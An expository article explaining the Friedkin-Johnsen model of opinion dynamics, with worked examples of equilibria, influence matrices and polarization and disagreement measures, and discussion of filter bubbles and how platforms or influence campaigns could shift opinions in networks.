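# The Friedkin-Johnsen model of opinion dynamics, filter bubbles and the manipulation of social networks by outside actors

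## Background: filter bubbles, outside actors and opinion averaging

The Friedkin-Johnsen model describes mathematically how opinions change in a social network. In the model, each person repeatedly averages the opinions of the people around them with a fixed opinion of their own. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published it in 1990, well before social media. It is now a standard model in opinion dynamics, a field that Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, describe as fragmented across computer science, mathematics, physics and the social sciences. Computer scientists have since used the model to study how much the opinions of a whole network can change if a platform or a hostile outsider changes a little of what people see or say.

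A small change to one person's feed may spread far through a network, because that person passes some of the change on to friends, who pass some of it on to theirs. *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) compares such a system with water at 99 degrees Celsius, which one more degree can turn to steam. But people who average their opinions with their neighbours' also dilute an outsider's influence on any one of them. Which effect is stronger depends on the network and on how people respond to one another, and working that out takes a model.

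### Pariser's claim

In 2011, the American activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser published a book on personalization that gave the worry about platforms its best-known form. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, describes the systems behind Google and Facebook as prediction engines. They record what a user and similar users have clicked, predict what the user will want next, and select content accordingly. Each user therefore receives a unique body of information, which Pariser called a filter bubble. He granted that people had always favoured media that suited them, but argued that each user is alone in a filter bubble, while even a golf channel has other viewers. He added that users cannot see the filter at work or choose it the way a viewer knowingly chooses Fox News.

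Pariser offered some evidence in a talk from the same year, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*. He is a progressive who made a point of following conservatives, and one day he noticed that they had disappeared from his Facebook feed. He also asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the protests there. One friend's first page of results was full of the protests, while another's did not mention them. One feed and two screenshots are thin support for a claim about the whole web, and the idea got its force from the political argument. *The Filter Bubble*, an excerpt from his *New York Times* article of May 2011, argues that democracy needs citizens who engage with several viewpoints, and that a web offering people only what fits their established views limits that engagement.

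Many writers use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably, and Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) do so on purpose in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) separates the two by scale, so that a filter bubble surrounds an individual and an echo chamber surrounds a group. For a question about platforms, it is more useful to separate them by cause, as the Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* does. There, an echo chamber is an enclosed media space that magnifies messages and insulates them from rebuttal, whatever its cause. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that arises mainly because ranking algorithms select content for people who made no active choice. Someone who reads only one partisan print newspaper can therefore be in an echo chamber without any algorithm being involved.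 The review estimates that between six and eight per cent of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers, but that figure alone doesn't show the cause.

### Why observation cannot easily isolate the platform

By Pariser's own account, conservatives disappeared from his Facebook feed because he had been clicking on their links less than on those of his liberal friends. His choices shaped the feed, and the feed then shaped what he could choose, so a record of what he read would show only the combined effect of the two.

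Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that viewing histories show what people watched, but not what YouTube offered them or what they would have watched without recommendations. Audits, in which bots follow a fixed viewing rule, record the offers but lack a comparison with an otherwise identical user who ignored them. To provide that comparison, the study had four bots watch the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed only recommendations. The difference between the first bot and the other three measures the person's own preference. For heavy viewers of partisan videos, the recommendations were less partisan than what the viewers chose themselves.

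Influence between friends is just as hard to isolate. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem by asking whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Suppose Ian and Joey became friends through a love of roller coasters, and the taste for thrills that brought them together, which no researcher recorded, also makes them jump off bridges. Joey's jump today then predicts Ian's tomorrow even if Ian pays Joey no attention, because it is evidence that Joey likes thrills and therefore that his friend Ian does too. Shalizi and Thomas proved that observational data cannot identify influence in this situation without strong further assumptions, and that assuming purely linear relationships is not enough. Researchers have to measure the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that drives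 either the friendship or the behaviour. This matters for averaging models, which are linear, because agreement between friends is not enough to measure how strongly they influence each other.

It also helps explain why empirical studies disagree. Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 gave mixed results and 26 gave little or no support. Studies that look for clusters of similar users tend to find them, while studies that survey a person's whole media diet tend not to. But one would expect such clusters both from a filtering platform and from people who pick their own company. Hartmann and colleagues add that researchers have mostly examined either users' selectivity or recommender systems, so the interaction between the two remains unclear.

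Better records would help researchers measure the effect of content. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) starts from the fact that recommenders and chatbots select what they show partly at random. If a platform logged, beside each item it showed, one item it could have shown instead and the relative probability of the two, every display would become a small experiment on the effect of content. Few platforms routinely keep such logs. The logs that researchers do get also have gaps. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) notes that an article's presence on a list of news recommendations does not establish that the user looked at it.

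Randomized experiments are stronger evidence, but *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) points out that the choices of people who receive a new algorithm also affect people in the control group. This spillover is what researchers need to measure when they study how far a small change spreads through a social network. With a model, they can avoid the problem by running the same network twice, with and without the platform's change, but the result holds only as far as the model's assumptions do.

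### Outside actors and what they want

Several kinds of actors can alter a network without being ordinary members of it. A platform changes the ties between people by controlling how much of one person's output reaches another. Advertisers and news sources add a voice that many people hear at once. Influence campaigns run fake accounts, take over real ones, or spread stories meant to change the opinions people hold before they talk to anyone.

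Many of these actors want to promote a particular view, but others want people to quarrel. The US Special Counsel alleged both aims in an indictment of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans online. According to the indictment, the agency's operations came to include support for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and disparagement of Hillary Clinton, and the agency had "a strategic goal to sow discord in the U.S. political system". *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2020) quotes that phrase as a reason to study discord in its own right. The paper notes that earlier mathematical work had mostly assumed an intervener with a preferred opinion. An actor who wants discord behaves differently, and the paper cites analyses of Twitter data in which bots, some state-sponsored, argued both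 sides of disputes over race, vaccines and gun reform.

Shifting the average opinion is also arithmetically different from creating disagreement. If four people all hold opinion 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, a promoter who moves them all to 0.5 raises the average by 0.5 without creating any disagreement. Someone who instead moves two of them to 0.5 and the other two to −0.5 opens a gap of 1 between the pairs, while the average stays at 0.

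A platform may have neither aim. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) models a platform that tries only to keep users engaged by connecting them with content they are likely to agree with, so any polarization that follows is a by-product.

### People, ties and opinions as numbers

All of this work represents a network as a set of people, ties between pairs of them, and a weight on each tie. The weight is larger for pairs who interact more, and a weight of zero means there is no tie. When a platform shows Ann more of Ben's posts, the weight of their tie goes up. In the simplest version, ties are mutual, so the weight is the same in both directions. With one-way ties, a celebrity can influence a million followers without being influenced by them.

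In the model, an opinion is a single number between two poles. Chitra and Musco use −1 and 1 for the most extreme positions on an issue and 0 for neutrality. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes how surveys supply such numbers. The European Social Survey, for example, asks people to place themselves from 0 (European unification has already gone too far) to 10 (it should go further). Subtracting 5 and dividing by 5 converts these answers to the −1 to 1 scale, so an 8 becomes 0.6. A single number suits a question with two sides and a middle, but it works badly when people choose among several unordered options or when the reasons behind a position matter as much as the position.

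### DeGroot's averaging model

The simplest account of influence on such a network bears the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. In every round each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the current opinions around them, usually including their own. If xⱼ(t) is person j's opinion in round t, and pᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j, then

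xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where each person's shares add up to 1. The shares come from the weights: divide each weight by the person's total.

Suppose Ann's opinion starts at 1 and Ben's at −1, with a tie of weight 1 between them. Ann gives her own opinion weight 3, so her shares are 3/4 for herself and 1/4 for Ben. Ben gives his own opinion weight 1, so his shares are 1/2 for himself and 1/2 for Ann. After one round, Ann's opinion is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.5, and Ben's is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0.

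| Round | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.031 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size in each round, and both opinions approach 1/3. This limit is closer to Ann's starting opinion than to Ben's because she gives her own opinion more weight than he gives his. It is the average of their starting opinions weighted by their total weights, 4 for Ann and 2 for Ben, which is (4 × 1 + 2 × (−1)) / 6 = 1/3. When ties are mutual, the same weighted average gives the limit in a network of any size.

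Networks of any size reach consensus if the attention shares stay fixed, everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, and the network is connected, so that a chain of influence leads from each person to every other. An average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion in the network cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. After one round, the lowest opinion has entered the averages of everyone who listens to its holder, and after two rounds, the averages of everyone who listens to them. In a network of n people, it reaches everybody after at most n − 1 rounds. By then everyone's opinion is below the old maximum by at least some fixed fraction of the range, so the range shrinks by at least that fraction every n − 1 rounds and goes to zero. The weight on one's own opinion matters because Ann and Ben would swap 1 and −1 forever if each simply copied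 the other.

A weak tie slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it. If Ann and Ben each give the other a share of just 0.01, the gap between them shrinks by 2 per cent a round and takes about 34 rounds to halve. So in DeGroot's model, a platform that weakens ties across a political divide without cutting them can delay agreement and shift the opinion people settle on, but cannot create lasting division. A stubborn outsider, however, eventually prevails completely. If Ben never moves from −1 while Ann keeps giving him a quarter of her attention, the gap shrinks by a quarter every round and her opinion converges to his. Neither result closely resembles politics, where people still disagree after long contact and one loud account does not convert everyone.

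Under averaging, nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start, so the model cannot show like-minded people talking each other into more radical views. Keijzer and Mäs discuss two families of models without that limit. In reinforcement models, like-minded people exchange arguments that strengthen their shared position, and personalization increases polarization. In rejection models, people move away from those whose views they find too distant, and personalization reduces polarization because it keeps opponents apart. Keijzer and Mäs judged the experimental evidence too inconclusive to choose between the two families.

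Averaging models can explain lasting disagreement only with an additional assumption. In bounded-confidence models, people average only with those whose opinions lie within a set distance of their own. Groups whose opinions are too far apart stop influencing each other and settle on separate opinions, even if ties between them remain. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people continue to average with all their neighbours, but each person also has a fixed opinion that is included in their average every round.

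## How the Friedkin-Johnsen model represents stubbornness and susceptibility

The fixed opinion in each person's average began as a response to a decades-long dispute between sociologists who studied how groups get their members to conform and those who studied why people go on disagreeing. In *Social influence and opinions*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) argued that a single process of influence could produce both outcomes. In their model, a person's circumstances determine their opinion in the first round and keep exerting the same pull in later rounds, when the person also responds to what others think. If first opinions are similar and influence is strong, everyone settles near the group's mean. If first opinions vary widely or influence is weak, people can settle on different opinions.

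A person's innate opinion, s, is what they would think based on their circumstances alone, without any social influence, and it never changes. Their expressed opinion, z, is what they currently state, and it changes from round to round.

### Two forms of the update rule

The 1990 paper gave social influence the same weight for everyone in the group. Friedkin and Johnsen (1997), in *Social positions in influence networks*, explained why this weight and the weight on the innate opinion should add up to 1. Each new opinion is then an average, so nobody can end up outside the range of the innate opinions. Without that constraint, the model can produce opinions more extreme than any the group started with, a result they considered "grossly inconsistent with experimental evidence".

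Friedkin, in *Social Influence Network Theory*, later gave each person a weight of their own. The result is the susceptibility form of the model:

zᵢ(t+1) = (1 − aᵢ) sᵢ + aᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ zⱼ(t)

The attention shares pᵢⱼ are the same as in DeGroot's model. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds aᵢ, the person's susceptibility, which lies between 0 and 1. The person's stubbornness is 1 − aᵢ. If Ann has innate opinion 1 and susceptibility 0.6, and the opinions of the people around her average 0, her next opinion is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If everyone has susceptibility 1, the rule is the same as DeGroot's.

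People may also give a share of attention to their own current opinion. Friedkin set that share equal to the person's stubbornness, so someone with stubbornness 0.3 puts weight 0.3 on the innate opinion and a further 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on the current one. Many later papers let the two vary separately.

Much of the work on platforms, including that of Chitra and Musco, uses the unit-weight form instead:

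zᵢ(t+1) = (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(t)) / (1 + dᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the tie between i and j, and dᵢ is the sum of i's tie weights. The innate opinion enters the average with weight 1, as if it were one more neighbour, so its share is 1/(1 + dᵢ). The neighbours' combined share, dᵢ/(1 + dᵢ), is the person's susceptibility. It is 0.5 for someone with one tie of weight 1, 0.9 for someone with nine such ties and 0.99 for someone with ninety-nine. The unit-weight form therefore assumes that sociable people are more persuadable. This assumption results from fixing the innate opinion's weight at 1 and is not an empirical finding.

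Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, point out that this form leaves no separate control over susceptibility, and that it is popular because it is easy to handle mathematically. They also complain that researchers call every variant "the Friedkin-Johnsen model", which makes it hard to tell which result holds under which assumptions. An intermediate variant replaces the 1 with a personal weight kᵢ, so that susceptibility becomes dᵢ/(kᵢ + dᵢ) and the modeller can again choose it. Even then, more tie weight means more susceptibility. Suppose a person has innate weight 1 and total tie weight 4. If a platform doubles the weight of every tie just by showing them more of their friends, their stubbornness falls from 0.2 to 0.11.

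### Three people in a chain

Suppose A knows B and B knows C, with ties of weight 1, and A and C don't know each other. A's innate opinion is 1, and B's and C's are 0. In the unit-weight form, A and C each average their own innate opinion with B's expressed opinion, while B averages B's innate opinion with the expressed opinions of both A and C. Everyone starts by expressing their innate opinion.

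| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.278 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.639 | 0.222 | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.111 |
| Equilibrium | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

A's opinion doesn't reach C in the first round, because it has to pass through B. The opinions then swing above and below their final values, and from round 1 on, each one's distance from its final value shrinks to a third of its size every two rounds.

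We can find the equilibrium directly by solving for the opinions that the rule leaves unchanged. For A, B and C, this gives 2a = 1 + b, 3b = a + c and 2c = b. Substituting the equations for A and C into B's gives 3b = 1/2 + b, so b = 1/4, a = 5/8 and c = 1/8. The three opinions have moved closer together but still differ.

### The Laplacian and the equilibrium

The same calculation works for any network. At equilibrium, multiplying the unit-weight rule by 1 + dᵢ and moving the neighbours to the left gives

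zᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ) = sᵢ.

The sum measures how far person i stands from their neighbours. A matrix called the Laplacian, L, computes it for everyone at once. It has each person's total tie weight on the diagonal and minus the tie weights elsewhere. For the chain,

| L | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If z and s are the lists of everyone's expressed and innate opinions, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list as it is, the equations for all the people together are (I + L)z = s. Hence

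z = (I + L)⁻¹ s.

In the susceptibility form, let A be the diagonal matrix of susceptibilities and M the matrix of attention shares. Setting z(t+1) = z(t) in that rule gives z = (I − AM)⁻¹(I − A)s. Both formulas are linear in s, so doubling every innate opinion doubles every settled opinion.

### When opinions settle

In the unit-weight form, opinions always settle. If the same network runs twice with the same innate opinions but different opening statements, the innate opinions cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. For a person with d neighbours, the gap between the runs is therefore d/(1 + d) times the average of their neighbours' gaps in the previous round. The largest gap in the network shrinks every round, at least by the factor d/(1 + d) of the best-connected person, and goes to zero. Comparing a run with itself one round later shows, by the same argument, that the run settles.

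The opinions people first express therefore don't affect the equilibrium. Nor does an outsider who changes what someone says for a single day. To have a lasting effect, the outsider must change innate opinions, ties or susceptibilities, or apply pressure indefinitely.

The susceptibility form allows people to have no stubbornness, so convergence is not guaranteed. According to a theorem in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015), opinions settle at a single equilibrium, whatever the opening statements, exactly when every person either has some stubbornness or is influenced, directly or through others, by someone who does. If everyone in the network influences everyone else, directly or through others, one slightly stubborn person is enough. If a group of fully susceptible people is not influenced by anyone stubborn, even indirectly, its members follow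 DeGroot's rule among themselves, and the whole network settles only if they do.

Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, notes that opinions can settle faster when people are strongly attached to their innate opinions. If everyone has susceptibility 0.5, the gap between two runs of the model at least halves every round, whereas at 0.99 halving it may take 69 rounds.

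### One person's influence on another

For the chain, (I + L)⁻¹ is small enough to write out:

| Settled opinion of | Weight on A's innate opinion | Weight on B's | Weight on C's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| B | 2/8 | 4/8 | 2/8 |
| C | 1/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 |

Each row gives the weights that combine everyone's innate opinions into one person's settled opinion. C's settled opinion is one eighth of A's innate opinion, plus two eighths of B's and five eighths of C's own. An entry therefore measures one person's total influence on another through all the routes in the network. If something raises A's innate opinion by 0.8, C's settled opinion rises by 0.1, even though A and C have never met.

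In *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that the same entries can also be read as probabilities. A random walk starts at C. At each person with d ties of weight 1, it stops with probability 1/(1 + d) and otherwise moves to one of that person's neighbours at random. The probability that it stops at A is A's influence on C. The walk goes directly from C through B to A and stops there with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Walks that go back and forth before stopping at A add 1/24, for a total of 1/8. Sun and colleagues simulate such walks to estimate opinions in large networks without computing the whole matrix.

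They also quote limits on the weight a person's own innate opinion can keep, which is at least 1/(1 + d) and at most 2/(2 + d), where d is the total weight of that person's ties. For someone with 200 ties of weight 1, that is between about 0.5 and 1 per cent. So in the unit-weight form, a researcher who gives every contact on a social network a weight of 1 has nearly assumed that innate opinions don't count.

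Influence can also separate people who would agree if left alone. Friedkin and Johnsen's 1997 paper describes a group of eight people, with opinions from 0 to 100, split into two cliques of four. The cliques' leaders are at 0 and 100, and one member of each clique has a tie to the other clique. These two bridging members both have innate opinion 50. They settle 12.2 points apart when everyone's susceptibility is 0.25, and 35 points apart when it is 0.75, because each is influenced mainly by their own clique. The whole group, including these two, comes together near 50 only as susceptibility approaches 1.

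### What happens to the average

In the chain, the settled opinions 5/8, 1/4 and 1/8 add up to 1, as do the innate opinions. The two sums are always equal in the unit-weight form with mutual ties. Adding up everyone's equilibrium equations gives the sum of the settled opinions plus the neighbour terms on one side, and the sum of the innate opinions on the other. Each tie contributes w(zᵢ − zⱼ) to i's equation and w(zⱼ − zᵢ) to j's, so the neighbour terms cancel. The average settled opinion therefore equals the average innate opinion, even though people have persuaded each other.

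The columns of the influence table add up to 1 for the same reason, so every person has the same total influence, however many friends they have. B's opinion reaches more people directly than A's does, but B keeps less of it because B is more easily persuaded, and the two effects cancel exactly. An outsider who can change one person's innate opinion by a given amount therefore shifts the network's average opinion by the same amount whichever person they choose. Rearranging mutual ties can't shift the average, although it can change how far apart people's opinions are.

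Both results generally fail in the susceptibility form. In the chain, the unit-weight form gives A and C susceptibility 1/2 and B susceptibility 2/3. If B's susceptibility is also 1/2 and B still listens equally to A and C, then with innate opinions of 1, 0 and 0, A, B and C settle at 7/12, 1/6 and 1/12, and the average falls from 0.333 to 0.278. If B is the one with innate opinion 1, B settles at 2/3 and the other two at 1/3, and the average rises to 0.444. B still influences two people but is now less susceptible than the unit-weight form would make someone with two connections, so B is the best target for anyone who wants to move the group.

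Friedkin's own application shows how lopsided influence can become. He studied 267 people in five groups involved in running school districts, who disagreed over whether schools with low-achieving students should get extra resources. In one group, 46 per cent favoured a flat allocation by number of students. That share fell to 10 per cent in a simulation where one central-office official became indifferent, and to 2 per cent when that official switched sides. Friedkin had no direct measure of the innate opinions and used the model to infer them from the settled ones, so these figures illustrate the model but don't test it.

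Susceptibility can also be a target. Boudourides shows that the effect of making one person slightly more susceptible is proportional to the gap between what they hear and their innate opinion, and that it spreads to others in proportion to that person's reach. Making someone more susceptible therefore changes nothing if their neighbours already agree with their innate opinion.

### Opinion formation as a game

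The averaging rule has a second interpretation, in which people choose their opinions. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, give each person a cost with two parts:

(zᵢ − sᵢ)² + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

In an equivalent game, each person incurs a penalty for departing from their innate opinion and for disagreeing with neighbours. Given the neighbours' opinions, the choice that minimises this penalty is exactly the weighted average in the unit-weight rule, as setting the derivative to zero shows. In each round of averaging, everyone therefore picks their best response to the opinions others last expressed. The model's equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can lower their own penalty by changing only their own opinion. This equivalence does not show that people feel such penalties, since plain averaging would produce the same behaviour, but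 it lets us ask how good the outcome is for the group.

The opinions people settle on do not minimize the total cost, because people ignore the costs they cause others. If the innate opinions in the earlier chain are 0, 1/2 and 1, the middle person has no reason to move, and the outer two settle at 1/4 and 3/4. Each person then has a cost of 1/8, for a total of 3/8. If the outer two moved on to 1/3 and 2/3, they would each be slightly worse off, but the middle person would gain more than they lost, and the total would fall to 1/3, the lowest possible. The settled total is therefore 9/8 of the minimum. Bindel and colleagues proved that with mutual ties this ratio is never higher, whatever the network and the innate opinions.

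Their proof splits the innate opinions into patterns that the Laplacian only stretches. In the chain, the pattern (−1, 0, 1) is one: applying L to it returns the same pattern multiplied by 1. The multiplier μ is called an eigenvalue. Averaging keeps the shape of such a pattern and shrinks it by the factor 1/(1 + μ), whereas the choice with the lowest total cost would shrink it by 1/(1 + 2μ), since each tie's disagreement appears in two people's costs. Working out both costs gives a ratio of

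1 + μ / (2(1 + μ)²).

The fraction μ/(1 + μ)² is never more than 1/4, the value it takes at μ = 1, so the ratio never exceeds 1 + 1/8. Any set of innate opinions is a mixture of these patterns, and the ratio for a mixture lies between the ratios of its parts. The bound also holds if people put different weights on their innate opinions, or if some nodes are news sources that never change their position.

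With one-way ties there is no such limit. Suppose 1,000 followers with innate opinion 0 all listen to a celebrity with innate opinion 1, who listens to nobody. Each follower settles at 1/2, with a cost of 1/2, for a total of 500. If the celebrity expressed 0 instead, the total would be 1. Adding a single tie from the celebrity back to one follower would bring the celebrity down to 2/3 and the followers to 1/3, and cut the total to about 222. The 9/8 bound therefore applies to groups of friends, who listen to each other, but not to audiences. Even among friends, it compares two outcomes on the same network, so it does not limit what a platform can do by changing the network.

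### Fully stubborn agents

A fully stubborn agent has susceptibility 0 and never changes its opinion. In the unit-weight form, every agent with a tie has susceptibility above 0, but susceptibility approaches 0 if the personal weight k on the innate opinion grows without limit. Biondi and colleagues call only fully stubborn agents "stubborn", while *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (2025) uses the word for any agent with susceptibility below 1 and distinguishes fully from partially stubborn agents.

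If A in the original chain is fully stubborn at 1, B settles at 2/5 and C at 1/5. The average opinion rises to 0.533, from 0.333 when A was willing to compromise. B and C would move all the way to 1 in DeGroot's model, but here they stop short because they still give weight to their own innate opinions.

Bindel and colleagues treat an innate opinion as a private news source with a fixed position and a tie of weight 1, which makes an outsider's effect easier to picture. Several fixed sources in one person's feed can therefore merge into a single one at their weighted average. If someone with innate opinion 0 starts to follow a fully stubborn account at 1, also with weight 1, the effect is the same as replacing their innate opinion with 1/2 and giving it weight 2. The account pulls the person towards its position and leaves them less open to their friends.

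A person who refuses to compromise, even temporarily, can pull the group's final opinion towards their own. Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, model a series of negotiations in which the opinions at the end of one become the innate opinions of the next. After each negotiation there is a vote, and anyone whose opinion is too far from the median refuses to compromise in the next one. In their example, one of five people starts at 1 and the rest at 0, everyone gives equal weight to all five opinions, and anyone willing to compromise has stubbornness 0.1. If all five compromise throughout, they converge on the average of their starting opinions, 1/5. With the voting rule, the outlier stays at 1 in the first negotiation and draws the others up to 9/14. The outlier is then close enough to the median to start compromising, and the group converges on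 the new average, 5/7.

### Signed ties

So far, every tie has pulled people's opinions together. Researchers represent distrust by giving a tie a negative sign. *Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Opinion Dynamics on Signed Graphs* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which a person averages in friends' expressed opinions and the opposite of opponents' expressed opinions, so an opponent at 0.4 counts as −0.4. The equilibrium is still (I + L)⁻¹s, but the entry in the Laplacian L for a hostile tie is plus its weight instead of minus.

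If B and C in the original chain distrust each other, A and B still settle at 5/8 and 1/4, but C settles at −1/8. A's influence on C is now negative. C is also outside the range of the innate opinions, which were all 0 or 1, and the average has dropped to 1/4. With hostile ties, settled opinions need not be weighted averages of innate ones, so the guarantee that Friedkin and Johnsen built into the model in 1990 no longer holds. With friendly ties, adding the same number to every innate opinion adds it to every settled opinion. This fails with hostile ties because the opposite of an opinion depends on where zero is, so a signed model needs an issue with a real neutral point to serve as zero.

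## How polarization and disagreement are measured in the model

To compare settled opinions across networks, or before and after an outsider intervenes, researchers condense them into a few numbers. Three sums are standard, and Sun and colleagues still used them in 2026:

P = Σᵢ (zᵢ − m)²

D = Σ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)², with each tie counted once

I = Σᵢ (zᵢ − sᵢ)²

P is polarization, the total squared distance of the expressed opinions from their average m. D is disagreement, which covers only pairs of people with a tie and gives heavier ties more weight. I is internal conflict, the total squared distance between what people express and their innate opinions. For the chain of A, B and C, the sums come from these values:

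| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate opinion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Settled opinion | 5/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| Settled opinion minus the average, 1/3 | 7/24 | −2/24 | −5/24 |
| Settled minus innate opinion | −3/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |

Squaring the entries in the third row and adding them gives P = 78/576 = 13/96, or about 0.135. The same calculation on the last row gives I = 14/64, or about 0.219. The two ties have gaps of 3/8 and 1/8, and the sum of their squares is D = 10/64, or about 0.156. Many papers call P the variance of opinions, but the ordinary variance is P divided by the number of people, which is about 0.045 here.

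### Formulas in s and L

In the unit-weight form with mutual ties, the innate and settled opinions have the same average. Subtracting it from every opinion changes none of the three sums. With s and z centred in this way, the equilibrium formula z = (I + L)⁻¹s leads to the expressions that Xu, Bao and Zhang (2021), in *Fast Evaluation for Relevant Quantities of Opinion Dynamics*, collect:

P = z′z = s′(I + L)⁻² s

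D = z′Lz = s′(I + L)⁻¹ L (I + L)⁻¹ s

I = z′L²z = s′(I + L)⁻¹ L² (I + L)⁻¹ s

Here z′z is the sum of the squares of the entries in the list z. The letter I stands for the identity matrix when it appears next to L and for internal conflict when it appears on its own.

The formula for D works because Lz lists each person's total weighted distance from their neighbours. If we multiply each entry by that person's opinion and add the results, each tie contributes w zᵢ(zᵢ − zⱼ) from one end and w zⱼ(zⱼ − zᵢ) from the other, which sum to w(zᵢ − zⱼ)². The formula for I works because s − z = Lz at equilibrium, so the distance each person has moved from their innate opinion equals their total weighted distance from their neighbours. With these formulas, a researcher can change L or s and calculate the effect without simulating the rounds of averaging.

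### An identity that holds at equilibrium

Since s = z + Lz, the squared length of s is z′z + 2z′Lz + z′L²z. Therefore

P + 2D + I = s′s.

The right-hand side is the squared spread of the innate opinions, which *Towards Consensus* (2022) calls innate polarization. For the chain, the left side is 13/96 + 20/64 + 14/64 = 2/3, and the right side is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3. The right side contains no tie weights, so anyone who changes only the network can shift amounts between P, D and I but cannot change this total.

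The identity generally fails for opinions that have not settled. When A, B and C first state their innate opinions, P is 2/3, D is 1 and I is 0, so P + 2D + I is 8/3. Chitra and Musco overlook this restriction when they combine the identity with the fact that settled opinions minimize D + I, and conclude that settled opinions also maximize P + D. In the chain, however, P + D is 7/24 at equilibrium and 5/3 at the start. Their informal argument that a platform trying to reduce disagreement should be expected to raise polarization depends on this mistake, but their simulations and their theorem about two communities do not.

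The identity also connects polarization with the penalties in Bindel and colleagues' game. Each tie's disagreement counts in two people's penalties, so the total penalty is I + 2D, which at equilibrium equals the innate spread minus P. The total penalty for compromising and for the remaining differences therefore grows as the network approaches consensus. Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, describe a similar paradox. They call P + D conflict and point out that friend suggestions that reduce it could leave people more stressed. This follows from writing the identity as (P + D) + (D + I) = s′s, since any change to the network that lowers P + D raises D + I by the same amount.

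### Polarization plus disagreement

Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, introduced P + D as an index because they wanted to find networks in which both are low. Adding the two formulas gives

P + D = s′(I + L)⁻¹ (I + L) (I + L)⁻¹ s = s′(I + L)⁻¹ s.

Polarization plus disagreement equals s′z, the sum of each person's centred innate opinion times their centred expressed opinion. For the three-person chain with innate opinions 1, 0 and 0, it is 7/24. Without centring, the same formula gives 5/8.

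Their example has three people with innate opinions 0, 0 and 1, and a recommender that can add one tie of weight 1. If it connects the two people who agree, no opinions change, so polarization P is 0.667 and disagreement D is 0. If it connects one of them with the third person, those two people's opinions settle at 1/3 and 2/3. P falls to 0.222, D rises to 0.111, and the index is halved. A recommender that minimized only disagreement would choose the first tie, which leaves polarization unchanged.

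Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis describe this as a trade-off, but P and D do not always move in opposite directions. Consider two people with innate opinions 1 and −1 and a single tie between them:

| Tie weight | Expressed opinions | P | D | I | P + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 0.8 and −0.8 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
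| 2 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.4 |

As the tie gets stronger, disagreement rises until the weight reaches 1/2 and then falls. Disagreement can therefore be 0.32 with either a weak tie and distant opinions or a strong tie and close opinions, although polarization is 16 times higher in the first case. This means a platform can achieve low disagreement through strong ties that bring opinions together or weak ties that leave them far apart.

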